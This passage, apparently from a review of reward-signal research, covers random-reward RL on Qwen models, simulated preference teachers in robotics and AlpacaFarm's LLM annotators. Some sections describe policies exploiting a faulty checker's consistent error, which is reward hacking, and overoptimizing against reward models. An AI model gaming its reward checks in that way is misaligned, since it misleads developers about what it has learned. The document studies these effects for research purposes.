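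On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, random rewards raised the model's score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The team also tried deliberately rewarding the model for matching incorrect answers and, separately, rewarding it for format alone, which meant putting its answer in a box. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an earlier account by one of the researchers, gives different figures for the gains than the paper does.

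| Reward | Gain in the early account (points) | Gain in the paper (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24.6 | 29.1 |
| Wrong answers | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 15.8 | 21.4 |
| Boxed format | 19.8 | 13.8 |

Both accounts report large gains from every reward, but they rank the coin toss and the boxed-format reward in opposite order, so small differences between the useless rewards probably don't mean much. Rewarding wrong answers still encourages a readable format, because the model can match the stored answer only if it states its own where the checker can find it. The coin toss is a cleaner control because it doesn't encourage anything.

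Spurious rewards that worked on Qwen models often failed to help Llama3 or OLMo2 models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty answer checkers, reports that some of these models got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems newer than the model.

### Clipping

The first explanation was clipping, a feature of the GRPO algorithm. GRPO can use one batch of answers for several updates, and clipping stops the policy from moving too far from the version that generated them. The program compares each token's new probability with its old one, and in these experiments it stopped raising a rewarded token's probability once it had risen by 20%.

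This limit affects rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.85 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.02. Coin-toss rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, but if clipping restricts rare tokens more, the policy may drift towards whatever it already tends to do.

Shao and colleagues suggest that this strengthened a useful behavior. Qwen2.5-Math often writes computer code while solving a problem, even though it can't run the code. During training with spurious rewards, the share of its answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. On this account, Llama3 and OLMo2 gained less because they had no equally useful behavior to strengthen.

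In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether clipping caused the gains by training the same Qwen model on coin-toss rewards with and without clipping. The model often improved without clipping, and some runs with clipping got worse. Clipping was also rare, affecting about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because under random rewards the ordinary part points in a different direction each time and tends to cancel out. The much smaller part due to clipping could still matter if it always pointed the same way.

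*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) also reports significant gains with clipping disabled. Its rewards depended on the answer's format and length rather than its correctness. Unlike random rewards, they favoured some answers over others. The experiment therefore shows that a model can improve without clipping or stored answers, but not that it can improve from random rewards.

Clipping seems to affect how varied the policy's answers are. In Chen and colleagues' Qwen runs, answers became more predictable with clipping and more varied without it, but scores did not reliably improve with either change. When they trained the model on harder competition problems, its accuracy rose and fell with little overall improvement.

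### Memorised test problems

MATH-500 is older than Qwen2.5, so the model may have seen its problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may well have memorized the answers to those problems too.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards helped Qwen retrieve these stored answers. The model already assigned a high probability to the right answer to a familiar problem, but not to the required format. Its score jumped once training taught it the format. The paper also found that responses overlapped more with reference text after training with spurious rewards than with correct ones. This suggests that correct rewards led the model to find some new ways of solving the problems.

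The best evidence comes from RandomCalculation, a test the researchers generated so that the model couldn't have memorised it. Random rewards produced no meaningful improvement on its ten-step problems, while correct rewards produced stable gains. Memorisation is therefore a convincing explanation for at least part of the jump on MATH-500. The result doesn't completely rule out a useful habit, because a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long calculations.

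*Reasoning or Memorization?* still relies on clipping to explain why random rewards favour likely answers. The runs without clipping therefore count against its explanation of how the model retrieved the answers, but not against the evidence that the model had memorised them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) treats the mechanism as an open problem and hypothesises that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

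### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues propose instead that a model is more likely to benefit from random rewards if it already solves most of the training problems. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem. Correct rewards would give the right answers a certain amount of credit as a group, and coin tosses misdirect some of it. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers are right, the expected loss of credit is

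$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G - n_c)}{G}$$

With 8 right answers out of 16, the expected loss is 4, and with 12 it is 3. The loss also varies less from group to group with 12 right answers, which fits the team's observation that training was smoother for models with higher starting scores.

But the formula can't explain an improvement. The expected loss is exactly the amount of credit that correct rewards would have given, so coin tosses give right answers no advantage on average. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with 4 right answers out of 16 loses as much as one with 12. The team shows that when most answers are right, more of the loss comes from failing to reward right answers and less from rewarding wrong ones. That is a reason to expect less harm, but it isn't clear why it would lead to a gain.

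The experiments are more persuasive. One used R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. With random rewards and no clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply when training became unstable at around step 150. With clipping, it improved about as much as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker and may also have memorised test problems, gained less.

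Chen's team concludes that memorisation can't account for the gains. But the team also reports that the distilled model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so this model isn't a clean test. The team also saw steady early gains when it trained the distilled model and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, on past AIME problems, though these were also public and may have been in the models' earlier training data.

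A weak starting score doesn't prevent a large gain, either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that told it to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, but had randomly chosen tokens in place of the problem. After 500 steps, the model's accuracy on held-out problems had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on random tokens without the instruction gave a very different result. The same contrast appeared with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

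This is hard to explain if benefiting from random rewards requires a high starting score. The model couldn't have learned to solve new kinds of problem from prompts that contained no problems, so it must already have had abilities it wasn't using. The instruction probably prompted it to write more usefully, and some of the random updates reinforced this. The experiment doesn't rule out memorised test answers, but it shows that the model doesn't need to practise on real problems to score much higher.

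That would also help to explain why researchers disagree. Strengthening a habit, retrieving an answer and using a better format can all raise the score without teaching the model any new maths, and which of these matters may vary by model. *Checking the Checkers* points out that the studies also used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and describes the question as open.

### The score before training

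Some of the reported gains may be due to starting scores that were too low. If a test underestimates what a model can do, almost any training that changes how the model writes could appear to improve it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results, and listed *Spurious Rewards* among those with discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

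*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Random rewards produced a similar gain, which makes it more likely that they also drew out something the model could already do.

However, Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell's team attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and to how researchers had tested the models.

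### Errors in answer checkers

A coin toss is an extreme case of a faulty answer checker. Real checkers make mistakes too. If a checker accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong answers with probability $f$, the average difference in reward between them is

$$J = t - f$$

A perfect checker has a J of 1. One that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8, so its rewards are still higher for right answers on average, but by a smaller margin. The coin toss has a J of 0. A checker that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J, and training on its rewards should make the policy worse. The experiments with Qwen show that J doesn't always predict how a benchmark score will change, because the model's existing behaviour can matter more than the reward.

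J is also an average, so it can be high even when the checker makes a consistent error. For example, a checker might be right 99% of the time but accept any answer containing a particular phrase. Its J is high at first, when the policy almost never writes the phrase. If the policy happens to write it, training reinforces it, and the policy may eventually write it every time. The policy can't exploit random errors like this, because no way of writing produces them reliably.

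Whether a model learns to exploit such an error during training depends partly on the model. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to produce the triggering text can't exploit the error. In one study it reviews, Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers primed it to do so, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A checker that seems safe with one model may therefore fail with another. The review also finds that the length of training and how readily the model can earn rewards honestly help determine whether errors only slow learning or do lasting damage.

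### What a rising benchmark score can show

A higher benchmark score shows that training changed the policy in a way that helps on that benchmark. To show that the reward contained useful information, developers also need to compare the result with training on a reward that lacks that information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 21.4 points with random rewards. Only the 7.7-point difference is evidence that the model learned something from correct rewards that it didn't learn from random ones. This figure is approximate, since correct rewards may have produced some of the other 21.4 points in a different way.

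The comparison with random rewards is more informative on problems written after the model's training data were collected, and with more than one family of models. On RandomCalculation, random rewards gave no meaningful improvement, so the gain from correct rewards is good evidence that the information in them mattered. Results on MATH-500 with a single Qwen model are much weaker evidence, and anyone using them to support a new kind of reward should at least test random rewards as well.

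A benchmark is also a poor way to find wiring errors. If a bug shuffled the rewards, Qwen's score on MATH-500 might still rise by 20 points, and the developer could reasonably conclude that the code was working. The 20-token rule is a better test because random rewards would not train the policy toward that length.

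## Simulated teachers in robot and game experiments

Researchers in robotics and games use simulated teachers to test whether a method can learn from comparisons, without having to hire human raters. A simulated teacher compares two behaviours using the task's own reward. A rule that scores answers by length can show that training code works, but it doesn't test learning from comparisons, because it gives every answer an exact score, whereas a human rater says only which of two behaviours is better.

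Christiano and colleagues used the simplest kind of simulated teacher, a program that always chose the clip with the higher total reward, or declared a tie if the totals were equal. Ties were fairly common in Atari games where points are rare, because both clips might contain none.

The team also had to keep the policy from learning the goal in some other way. They blacked out the on-screen score and, in Enduro, the speedometer. They also let a run continue after the robot fell over, because ending it early would have revealed something about the task.

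Unlike a person, this program never makes a mistake, so Lee and colleagues wrote SimTeacher, which has five settings for making the answers less perfect.

### SimTeacher line by line

SimTeacher takes two clips and goes through four steps:

1. **Skip.** It adds up the ground-truth reward in each clip. If even the higher total is below a skip threshold, it discards the pair, like a rater who sees nothing worth choosing in either clip.
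2. **Tie.** If the two totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it gives each clip 0.5.
3. **Choose.** Otherwise it draws a winner at random, using the probability below.
4. **Mistake.** With probability $\epsilon$, it swaps the answer.

The probability in the third step is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (S_A - S_B)}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the number of steps in the clip. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two additions. The rationality constant $\beta$ controls how much the gap between the clips matters. At 0 the answer is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the program comes to pick the higher score every time.

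The other addition, $\gamma$, makes the teacher short-sighted. It makes earlier rewards count less, as if the rater mainly remembered the end of the clip, whereas a discount factor in ordinary training makes later rewards count less. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about two-thirds of the weight. The skip and tie steps use the unweighted totals.

Suppose clip A earns rewards of 3, 1 and 1, and clip B earns 1, 1 and 2.9. A teacher that compares plain sums prefers A, by 5 to 4.9. A short-sighted teacher with $\gamma$ at 0.9 multiplies the three steps by 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so it prefers B, by 4.61 to 4.33.

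Lee's team tested six teachers, changing one setting at a time. They would treat this pair as follows:

| Teacher | What differs from the perfect teacher | Answer for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Nothing | Always A |
| Stoc | $\beta$ is 1 | A 52% of the time |
| Mistake | $\epsilon$ is 0.1 | A 90% of the time |
| Myopic | $\gamma$ is 0.9 | Always B |
| Equal | The tie threshold is above zero | A tie, if the threshold is above 0.1 |
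| Skip | The skip threshold is above zero | None, if the threshold is above 5 |

Stoc errs mainly when the two scores are close, as a rater might when the choice is hard. Mistake errs equally often on all pairs, like a rater who sometimes presses the wrong key. If A were ahead by 5 points instead of 0.1, Stoc would choose B less than 1% of the time, while Mistake would still choose it 10% of the time.

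Because rewards can be much larger on one task than on another, the team set the thresholds for Equal and Skip to a tenth of what the current policy earns, on average, over a clip. A policy that earns 600 points in 1,000 steps averages 30 over a 50-step clip, so each threshold would be 3. They kept $\beta$ at 1 on every task, so dividing every reward by ten would make Stoc's answers much closer to random, even though the best behaviour would be unchanged.

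### Human and simulated labels on the same tasks

Christiano's team ran the first well-known comparison of human and simulated labels. On the eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 labels nearly matched policies trained directly on the task's reward. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than the policies trained on the task's reward, perhaps because the reward model had learned to credit behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

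Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. At the low end, 700 human labels worked about as well as 350 simulated ones. The exception was the Ant task, where human labels worked better than simulated ones because the raters preferred upright robots. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

On seven Atari games, the team used 5,500 human labels per game. These often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels, or roughly 3,300. (The paper lists 350, 700 or 1,400 labels for the simulated Atari runs, as for the robot tasks, but its results refer to 3,300, so the smaller figures look like a copying error.) The team suggested that the human labels were less effective because raters made mistakes, contractors labelling the same run disagreed, and contractors worked at an uneven pace,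 so that too many labels came from similar moments in the game.

Simulated labels help separate these human problems from the limits of comparisons themselves. On Breakout and SpaceInvaders, even simulated labels never matched training on the game's score, so the raters can't be the whole explanation there. On Qbert, simulated labels eventually came close to doing so, so the raters are probably the reason the policy trained on human labels failed to get past the first level.

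On Enduro, human teachers had an advantage over simulated ones because they rewarded progress towards the next car. A simulated teacher that uses only the game's reward has little to compare until the car starts overtaking others.

The Atari curves for simulated teachers average three runs, but each curve for human teachers comes from a single run, so a gap between them on one game could be due to chance. On two robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers provided the human labels because time was short, and probably understood the tasks better than a contractor would.

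### Methods tuned on perfect teachers

Lee and colleagues used their six teachers to test two methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano's method. PEBBLE lets the robot explore before asking for any comparisons, and rescores its past experience whenever the reward model changes.

Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, which never pick the wrong clip, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Softening the labels, so that the preferred clip got 0.95 instead of 1, hardly helped.

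On Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, the methods learned more from the Equal and Skip teachers than from Oracle. Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost identical, and its label is then the same as for an obvious win. A tie label is more informative for such pairs because it records that the clips are about equally good.

Testing only on a perfect teacher can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods using both perfect labels and labels with errors. One of them, MRN, was designed to learn from few comparisons. The walking scores below are total rewards, and the scores for Hammer, a robot-arm task, are success rates.

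| Task | Perfect labels: PEBBLE | Perfect labels: MRN | Labels with errors: PEBBLE | Labels with errors: MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 914 | 692 | 537 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 683 | 209 | 140 |
| Hammer | 37% | 67% | 26% | 6% |

MRN was ahead on all three tasks when the labels were perfect but behind on all three when they contained errors. The scores with errors are averages over five error rates of up to 30%. Results varied widely between runs, especially on Hammer, so the individual figures are rough. But the same reversal on every task suggests that some of what helps a method learn from fewer labels also makes it depend more on each label being correct.

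Cheng's team proposed its own method, also called RIME, which checks each label against the reward model's predictions. It leaves moderately improbable labels out of training and reverses a label if the model gave the rater's choice a probability below one in a thousand. With 30% errors on Walker, RIME scored 741, compared with 431 for PEBBLE. The method is a sensible way to deal with SimTeacher's random mistakes, but whether it suits people depends on why their answers differ from the model's predictions.

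### A crowd of real raters

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple compared human and simulated labels much more thoroughly in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They trained the two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority's answer became the label. The study included 2,033 people from 46 countries.

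Each policy learned from 1,000 labels, which the team collected in ten rounds during the first 190,000 training steps. Training then continued to 500,000 steps without new labels. A score of 1 below means that a policy earned as much reward as a policy trained directly on the task's reward.

| Task | Human labels, up to the last round | Simulated labels, up to the last round | Human labels, afterwards | Simulated labels, afterwards |
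|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The gap between simulated and human teachers appeared after the last round of labels, when the policies were already fairly good and depended on what the reward model had learned. Up to that point, the results suggested that a simulated teacher was an excellent substitute for people.

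Human labels worked better than simulated ones in the first round. All the policies were still identical at that point, so the people and the program could judge exactly the same clips. After one round of labels and 20,000 more training steps, the human-label policies scored 0.66 on standing, 0.87 on walking and 1.01 on running, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for simulated labels. The researchers attributed the difference to ties, which people often declared and the program never did. This fits the Quadruped result, where a teacher that could declare ties was more useful than a perfect one.

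Human labels did better than simulated ones in that round, even though the two matched on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. These figures understate people's accuracy, because a pair that a person called a tie always counted as a mismatch.

It's harder to explain why human labels fell behind later. Metcalf's team argued that people struggle to tell clips apart once the behaviour is close to the target. But agreement between raters rose during training, from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team also suggested at one point that choosing between clips may have become easier.

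Standing is the most puzzling case. In the later rounds, the raters agreed with one another more on standing than on walking or running. Yet over all of training, their labels for standing matched the program's least, and the resulting policy ended up furthest behind. This may be because the raters shared an idea of good standing that differed from the programmed one.

Something similar may have happened with walking. The policy that learned to walk from human labels ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground. Christiano's team had told raters to judge the walker first on how well it moved to the right, and to use height as a tiebreaker. The instructions didn't mention keeping a foot on the ground, so a rater who followed them carefully would have preferred a fast run to a proper walk.

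Training on the 100 first-round pairs on which people agreed most didn't solve the problem either. The policy scored 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.87 with randomly chosen pairs. Standing also got worse, while running improved slightly.

### When people contradict the programmed reward

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found much more disagreement in two existing datasets of human labels for the Adroit Pen task, in which a simulated hand turns a pen to a target angle. The human labels contradicted the task's reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, compared with about 50% for labels chosen at random.

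The team thought the raters had made many errors. To test the effect of such errors, they added random ones to simulated labels on Quadruped. All the methods they tried got worse as the error rate approached 50%, and they concluded that the quality of the human labels was the main limit on their results for Adroit. People plausibly struggle to judge short clips of moving fingers.

Careless mistakes can't easily explain a contradiction rate above 50%. A rater who understands the task but often slips will still be right more than half the time, and one who guesses will be right about half the time. Raters would need to favour the lower-reward clip for some consistent reason to be wrong 60% of the time. With only 100 labels, random guessing would produce 55 or more contradictions about 18% of the time, but 60 or more only about 3% of the time. Counting ties as contradictions would also inflate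 the rate.

The other interpretation is that the raters were judging something different from what the reward measures. Suppose the pen stays close to the target angle in one clip, while in the other the hand turns it smoothly from a bad angle towards the right one. A reward for being close to the target would favour the first clip. A rater might reasonably choose the second because the hand moves skilfully, much as the regret account of preferences would predict. The label would then count as an error, even though neither the rater nor the reward was faulty.

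The policies trained on these labels give some support to this view. Measured by the task's own reward, Yang's method scored 70.2 on the first dataset and 89.0 on the second, and an older method, DPPO, scored 76.3 and 75.1. These scores would be surprising if most of the labels had pointed away from the goal.

However, these policies learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded movements, and offline methods can do well even with a wrong reward if they stay close to good recordings. Yang's team knew of this problem and chose other tasks for its main experiments partly to avoid it. On the Pen task, training also included a term that encouraged the policy to imitate the recordings. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the labels were informative. Training the same policies on shuffled labels would be a useful control, because if the scores stayed high, the labels couldn't have contributed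 much.

In a smaller experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and told them only the goal. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a backflip reward that experts had written by hand. Yet with just 100 of these labels, the RIME method trained the robot to do one backflip after another.

That is a much better result than the team's simulations would suggest. On Walker, with 500 labels, raising the rate of random errors from 10% to 30% cut RIME's score from 909 to 493. The tasks are different, so the comparison is loose, but the students' disagreements seem to have done less harm than random errors would have. Perhaps the disagreements mostly concerned clips of nearly equal quality, or perhaps the students were rewarding something useful that the experts' formula didn't capture.

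The right response to a very surprising label depends on why the rater chose it. If the rater made a mistake, reversing the label corrects the data. If raters consistently want something the reward model hasn't learned yet, reversing the label teaches the model the opposite of what they want. For the Adroit dataset with 60% contradictions, a mismatch between the reward and the raters' judgement seems more likely than carelessness alone. Asking raters why they chose as they did would be a direct way to find out.

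### More kinds of feedback and more kinds of rater

Comparisons are only one way to teach a robot. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, wrote a program that simulates six:

| Feedback | How the program produces it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Sorts clips by total reward into ten bands, scored 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Picks the clip with the higher total and drops pairs that are too close |
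| Demonstration | Records what a fully trained policy does |
| Correction | Pairs a clip with a trained policy's better attempt from the same starting point |
| Description | Groups similar situations and actions, and gives each group its average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Compares two of these groups |

The team trained reward models on each of six kinds of feedback across ten tasks. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations worked best on Swimmer, a swimming robot. On some tasks, including Swimmer and Ant, training on the true reward worked much better than training on any of the learned reward models.

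The success of descriptions may be due in large part to the simulation. The program can supply up to 10,000 groups of situations, each with its exact average reward, which no person could do. The paper acknowledges that descriptions would be difficult to collect in practice. Comparisons of simulated feedback generally have this problem, because the result depends on how much a program can express in each form, and people may find some forms far harder than others.

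*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who want different things, with 30 scripted users for each robot task. On Ant, for example, a program scores the robot from 0 to 1 on how stable its posture is, how straight it travels and how closely it keeps to a target speed. Each user weights these three scores differently and calls a clip good if the weighted total is above 0.5.

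Suppose a clip scores 0.4 for posture, 0.9 for direction and 0.8 for speed. A user who weights these at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would give the clip 0.54 and call it good. A second user, who cares almost only about posture and uses weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, would give it 0.445 and call it bad. Each answer is correct for the user who gave it, but a standard simulated teacher would have to treat one of them as a mistake.

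Kim's team used these users to test a method that sorts them into a few groups and trains one policy for each group. With 50 or 100 labels per user, three or five group policies satisfied users better than a single shared policy or 30 individual ones. The group policies also did better among the least satisfied 30% of users, and their advantage largely persisted when the team altered 16% or 28% of the labels. The team left tests with real people to future work.

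These users are more varied than a single teacher, but all 30 judge the same three qualities and differ only in how they weight them. A real user might dislike the noise the robot makes, which none of the measures covers. The program also picks one of B-Pref's five kinds of error separately for each label, so the same user might be short-sighted about one clip and careless about the next. Real people tend to have lasting habits in how they judge, and a reward model can learn a habit as if it were part of the goal.

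Researchers also largely guess how much error to simulate. Metz and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the underlying rewards and said that fitting the noise to measurements of real people would make the experiments more realistic. Cheng and colleagues called for a closer look at how real people's mistakes differ from those simulated in B-Pref.

Simulated teachers also have more information than people do, because a program reads the exact reward while a person has to work out what is happening from a short video. SimTeacher's Skip setting imitates people's refusal to judge some pairs, but it discards a pair when both clips earn little reward. Christiano's contractors could answer "can't tell" when a clip made no sense to them, and the instructions for the pendulum task warned that the pendulum would often be off the screen. SimTeacher has no setting for clips that are excellent but impossible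 to judge from the video.

SimTeacher's settings also don't change with experience. Christiano's team asked its Atari raters to play each game for five minutes before judging it, because short clips are hard to follow for someone who has never played. After a thousand comparisons, a human rater may understand the game much better, or may be tired. SimTeacher's thresholds do rise as the policy improves, but its error rate and memory of each clip stay the same.

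Some researchers have replaced the script with a model that chooses between the clips. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained one in *VLP* to judge videos of a robot arm against a written instruction. Its choices matched a scripted teacher's 93% to 100% of the time on four tasks. This is a good result if the script reflects what people want. But if people would disagree with the script, a model that judged the clips as people do would score lower.

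## Language models standing in for human raters

Text has no built-in reward for a scripted teacher to look up, so researchers often use language models as raters. Some are studying a training method and want a model that imitates the people who would normally label the data. Others are building a model for release and want to replace those people, which developers call AI feedback.

### Imitating people and replacing them

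A researcher testing a method needs simulated raters that disagree and make mistakes about as often as people do, while a developer who needs labels for a finished model wants each label to be as good as possible.

The aims of labelling well and imitating a crowd of raters conflict even when no rater is careless. Suppose that on every question 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always gives the majority's answer will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. The model is therefore a very good labeller but a poor imitation of a crowd, because it never chooses the minority's answer.

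Dubois and colleagues similarly distinguished AlpacaFarm, their simulator, from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using a model's feedback to make a chatbot more helpful and harmless. Unlike Constitutional AI, AlpacaFarm adds random errors to its labels to mimic human raters.

### From two answers to one label

The prompt for an LLM annotator usually contains the user's request, two answers and some guidelines. Small details can change the result. Dubois and colleagues found that their models often favoured whichever answer came first, so they randomised the order. ChatGPT sometimes declined to choose, so the team made words such as "Neither" and "Both" less likely in its output. They also had it write a short explanation with its choice.

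Developers can also have a model judge the same pair of answers several times and keep the majority's choice. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model judge each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order. On average, 92% of the votes on helpfulness and 88% of those on summaries matched the majority. The labels were therefore stable, but the team notes that a stable label may still differ from what people would choose.

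A gold reward model, such as the one Gao and colleagues used to study overoptimization, scores each answer separately instead. For *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues trained Google's Gemini Pro as one, using human comparisons that Anthropic had published. Their program converts the scores of two answers into a Bradley-Terry probability and chooses between them at random according to that probability, as does the later simulator in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*.

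For one pair in the paper, the stronger answer had a 57.5% probability of winning, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.3. The weaker answer wins the other 42.5% of the time, so repeated labels would show how close the two answers are.

On held-out comparisons, people had chosen the higher-scoring answer 75.5% of the time for helpfulness and 74.8% for harmlessness. Two labels sampled for the same pair match only about 62% of the time. If the simulator's probabilities are accurate, a sampled label should also match a person's label about that often, because both are drawn from the same probabilities. That would be close to the 63% agreement between raters that Banerjee and colleagues cite for Anthropic's helpfulness data.

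Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret the 62% as disagreement between different raters, because they think one person is unlikely to keep changing their answer to the same question. The survey research that Ghafouri and colleagues draw on gives some reason to doubt this. But a reward model trained on the labels can't distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency within one rater, because its training data doesn't identify who gave each label.

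The same simulator also judged the trained models, so a policy that learned the simulator's mistakes would still score well. The team's main finding was that carefully choosing which answers to compare could cut the number of labels needed tenfold. The experiment measured this only with simulated preferences, though it may well hold for people too.

A simulator that gives each answer one score also can't represent every pattern of preference. If three equal groups of people rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite evidence that human choices form such circles. They also trained two 8-billion-parameter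 models, one that scored answers separately and one that read both answers together. On benchmark comparisons of reasoning, the model that read both together was right 94.8% of the time, against 87.8% for the other. On other kinds of comparison the two were about equally accurate.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated crowd

AlpacaFarm (2023) is one of the most careful tests of whether experiments with simulated raters lead to the same conclusions as experiments with people. Dubois and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model and collected preferences between its answers to 10,000 instructions, once from a simulated crowd and once from crowdworkers. They then trained models on each set of labels.

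Five of the simulated crowd's 13 annotators ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts and examples differed, and one was instructed to favour long answers and another to favour short ones. For training, the team also flipped 25% of the labels at random. The program did this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, which halves the cost. Half of the coin tosses match the original label, so only a quarter of all labels change.

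Without label flipping, the simulated crowd agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker and 68% for a single GPT-4 prompt. Flipping a quarter of the labels would reduce the simulated crowd's agreement to about 58%, but it wouldn't change which answer wins on average.

The human ratings used as the standard weren't completely independent of the models. From 34 applicants, the team chose 16 crowdworkers whose answers matched the researchers' own more than 70% of the time. It later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That person may well have been guessing, but removing raters for this reason favours people who judge as GPT-4 does.

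The team compared the two versions of the experiment using each model's win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which judges preferred its answer to Davinci003's. Best-of-1024 picks the highest-reward answer out of 1,024, and expert iteration trains the policy on answers selected in a similar way. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this kind of training.

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
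|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two columns give the same order except for the models fine-tuned on example answers, which swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.94. The paper's headline figure of 0.98 also includes models that the team hadn't trained on preferences, from an untuned LLaMA to GPT-4. The lower figure is more informative because the extra models test only the judges, and most differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly.

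Only four of the six entries in the table learned from preference labels. They ranked in the same order in both columns, which is good evidence that the simulator can help researchers choose between methods, but four is a small sample. Two more methods did badly in simulation and never had a human test, so the team wouldn't have noticed if the simulator had been wrong about them. Training settings transferred less well than the order. For PPO, the team chose a KL penalty ten times as strong with human labels as with simulated ones.

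### A rater that varies too little

Dubois and colleagues measured how much raters vary by checking how often one answer differs from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the simulated crowd with flipped labels, 0.26 for the same crowd without them, and only 0.10 for a single GPT-4 prompt.

That consistency made GPT-4 misleading as a simulator. With human labels, optimizing harder against the reward model improved win rates at first and then lowered them. The noisy crowd reproduced this overoptimization, but with GPT-4 labels the win rates didn't fall. GPT-4 labels also made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO, although PPO did better with human labels. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 labels would have chosen the wrong method and optimized it for too long.

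Further tests showed that the flipped labels mattered more than the variety of annotators. Overoptimization didn't appear with the 13 annotators when no labels were flipped, but it seemed to appear with GPT-4 when labels were flipped. The team tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced the effect. The simulator therefore matches a human result the team already knew about. For a new kind of task, researchers would probably need some human labels to decide how much noise to add.

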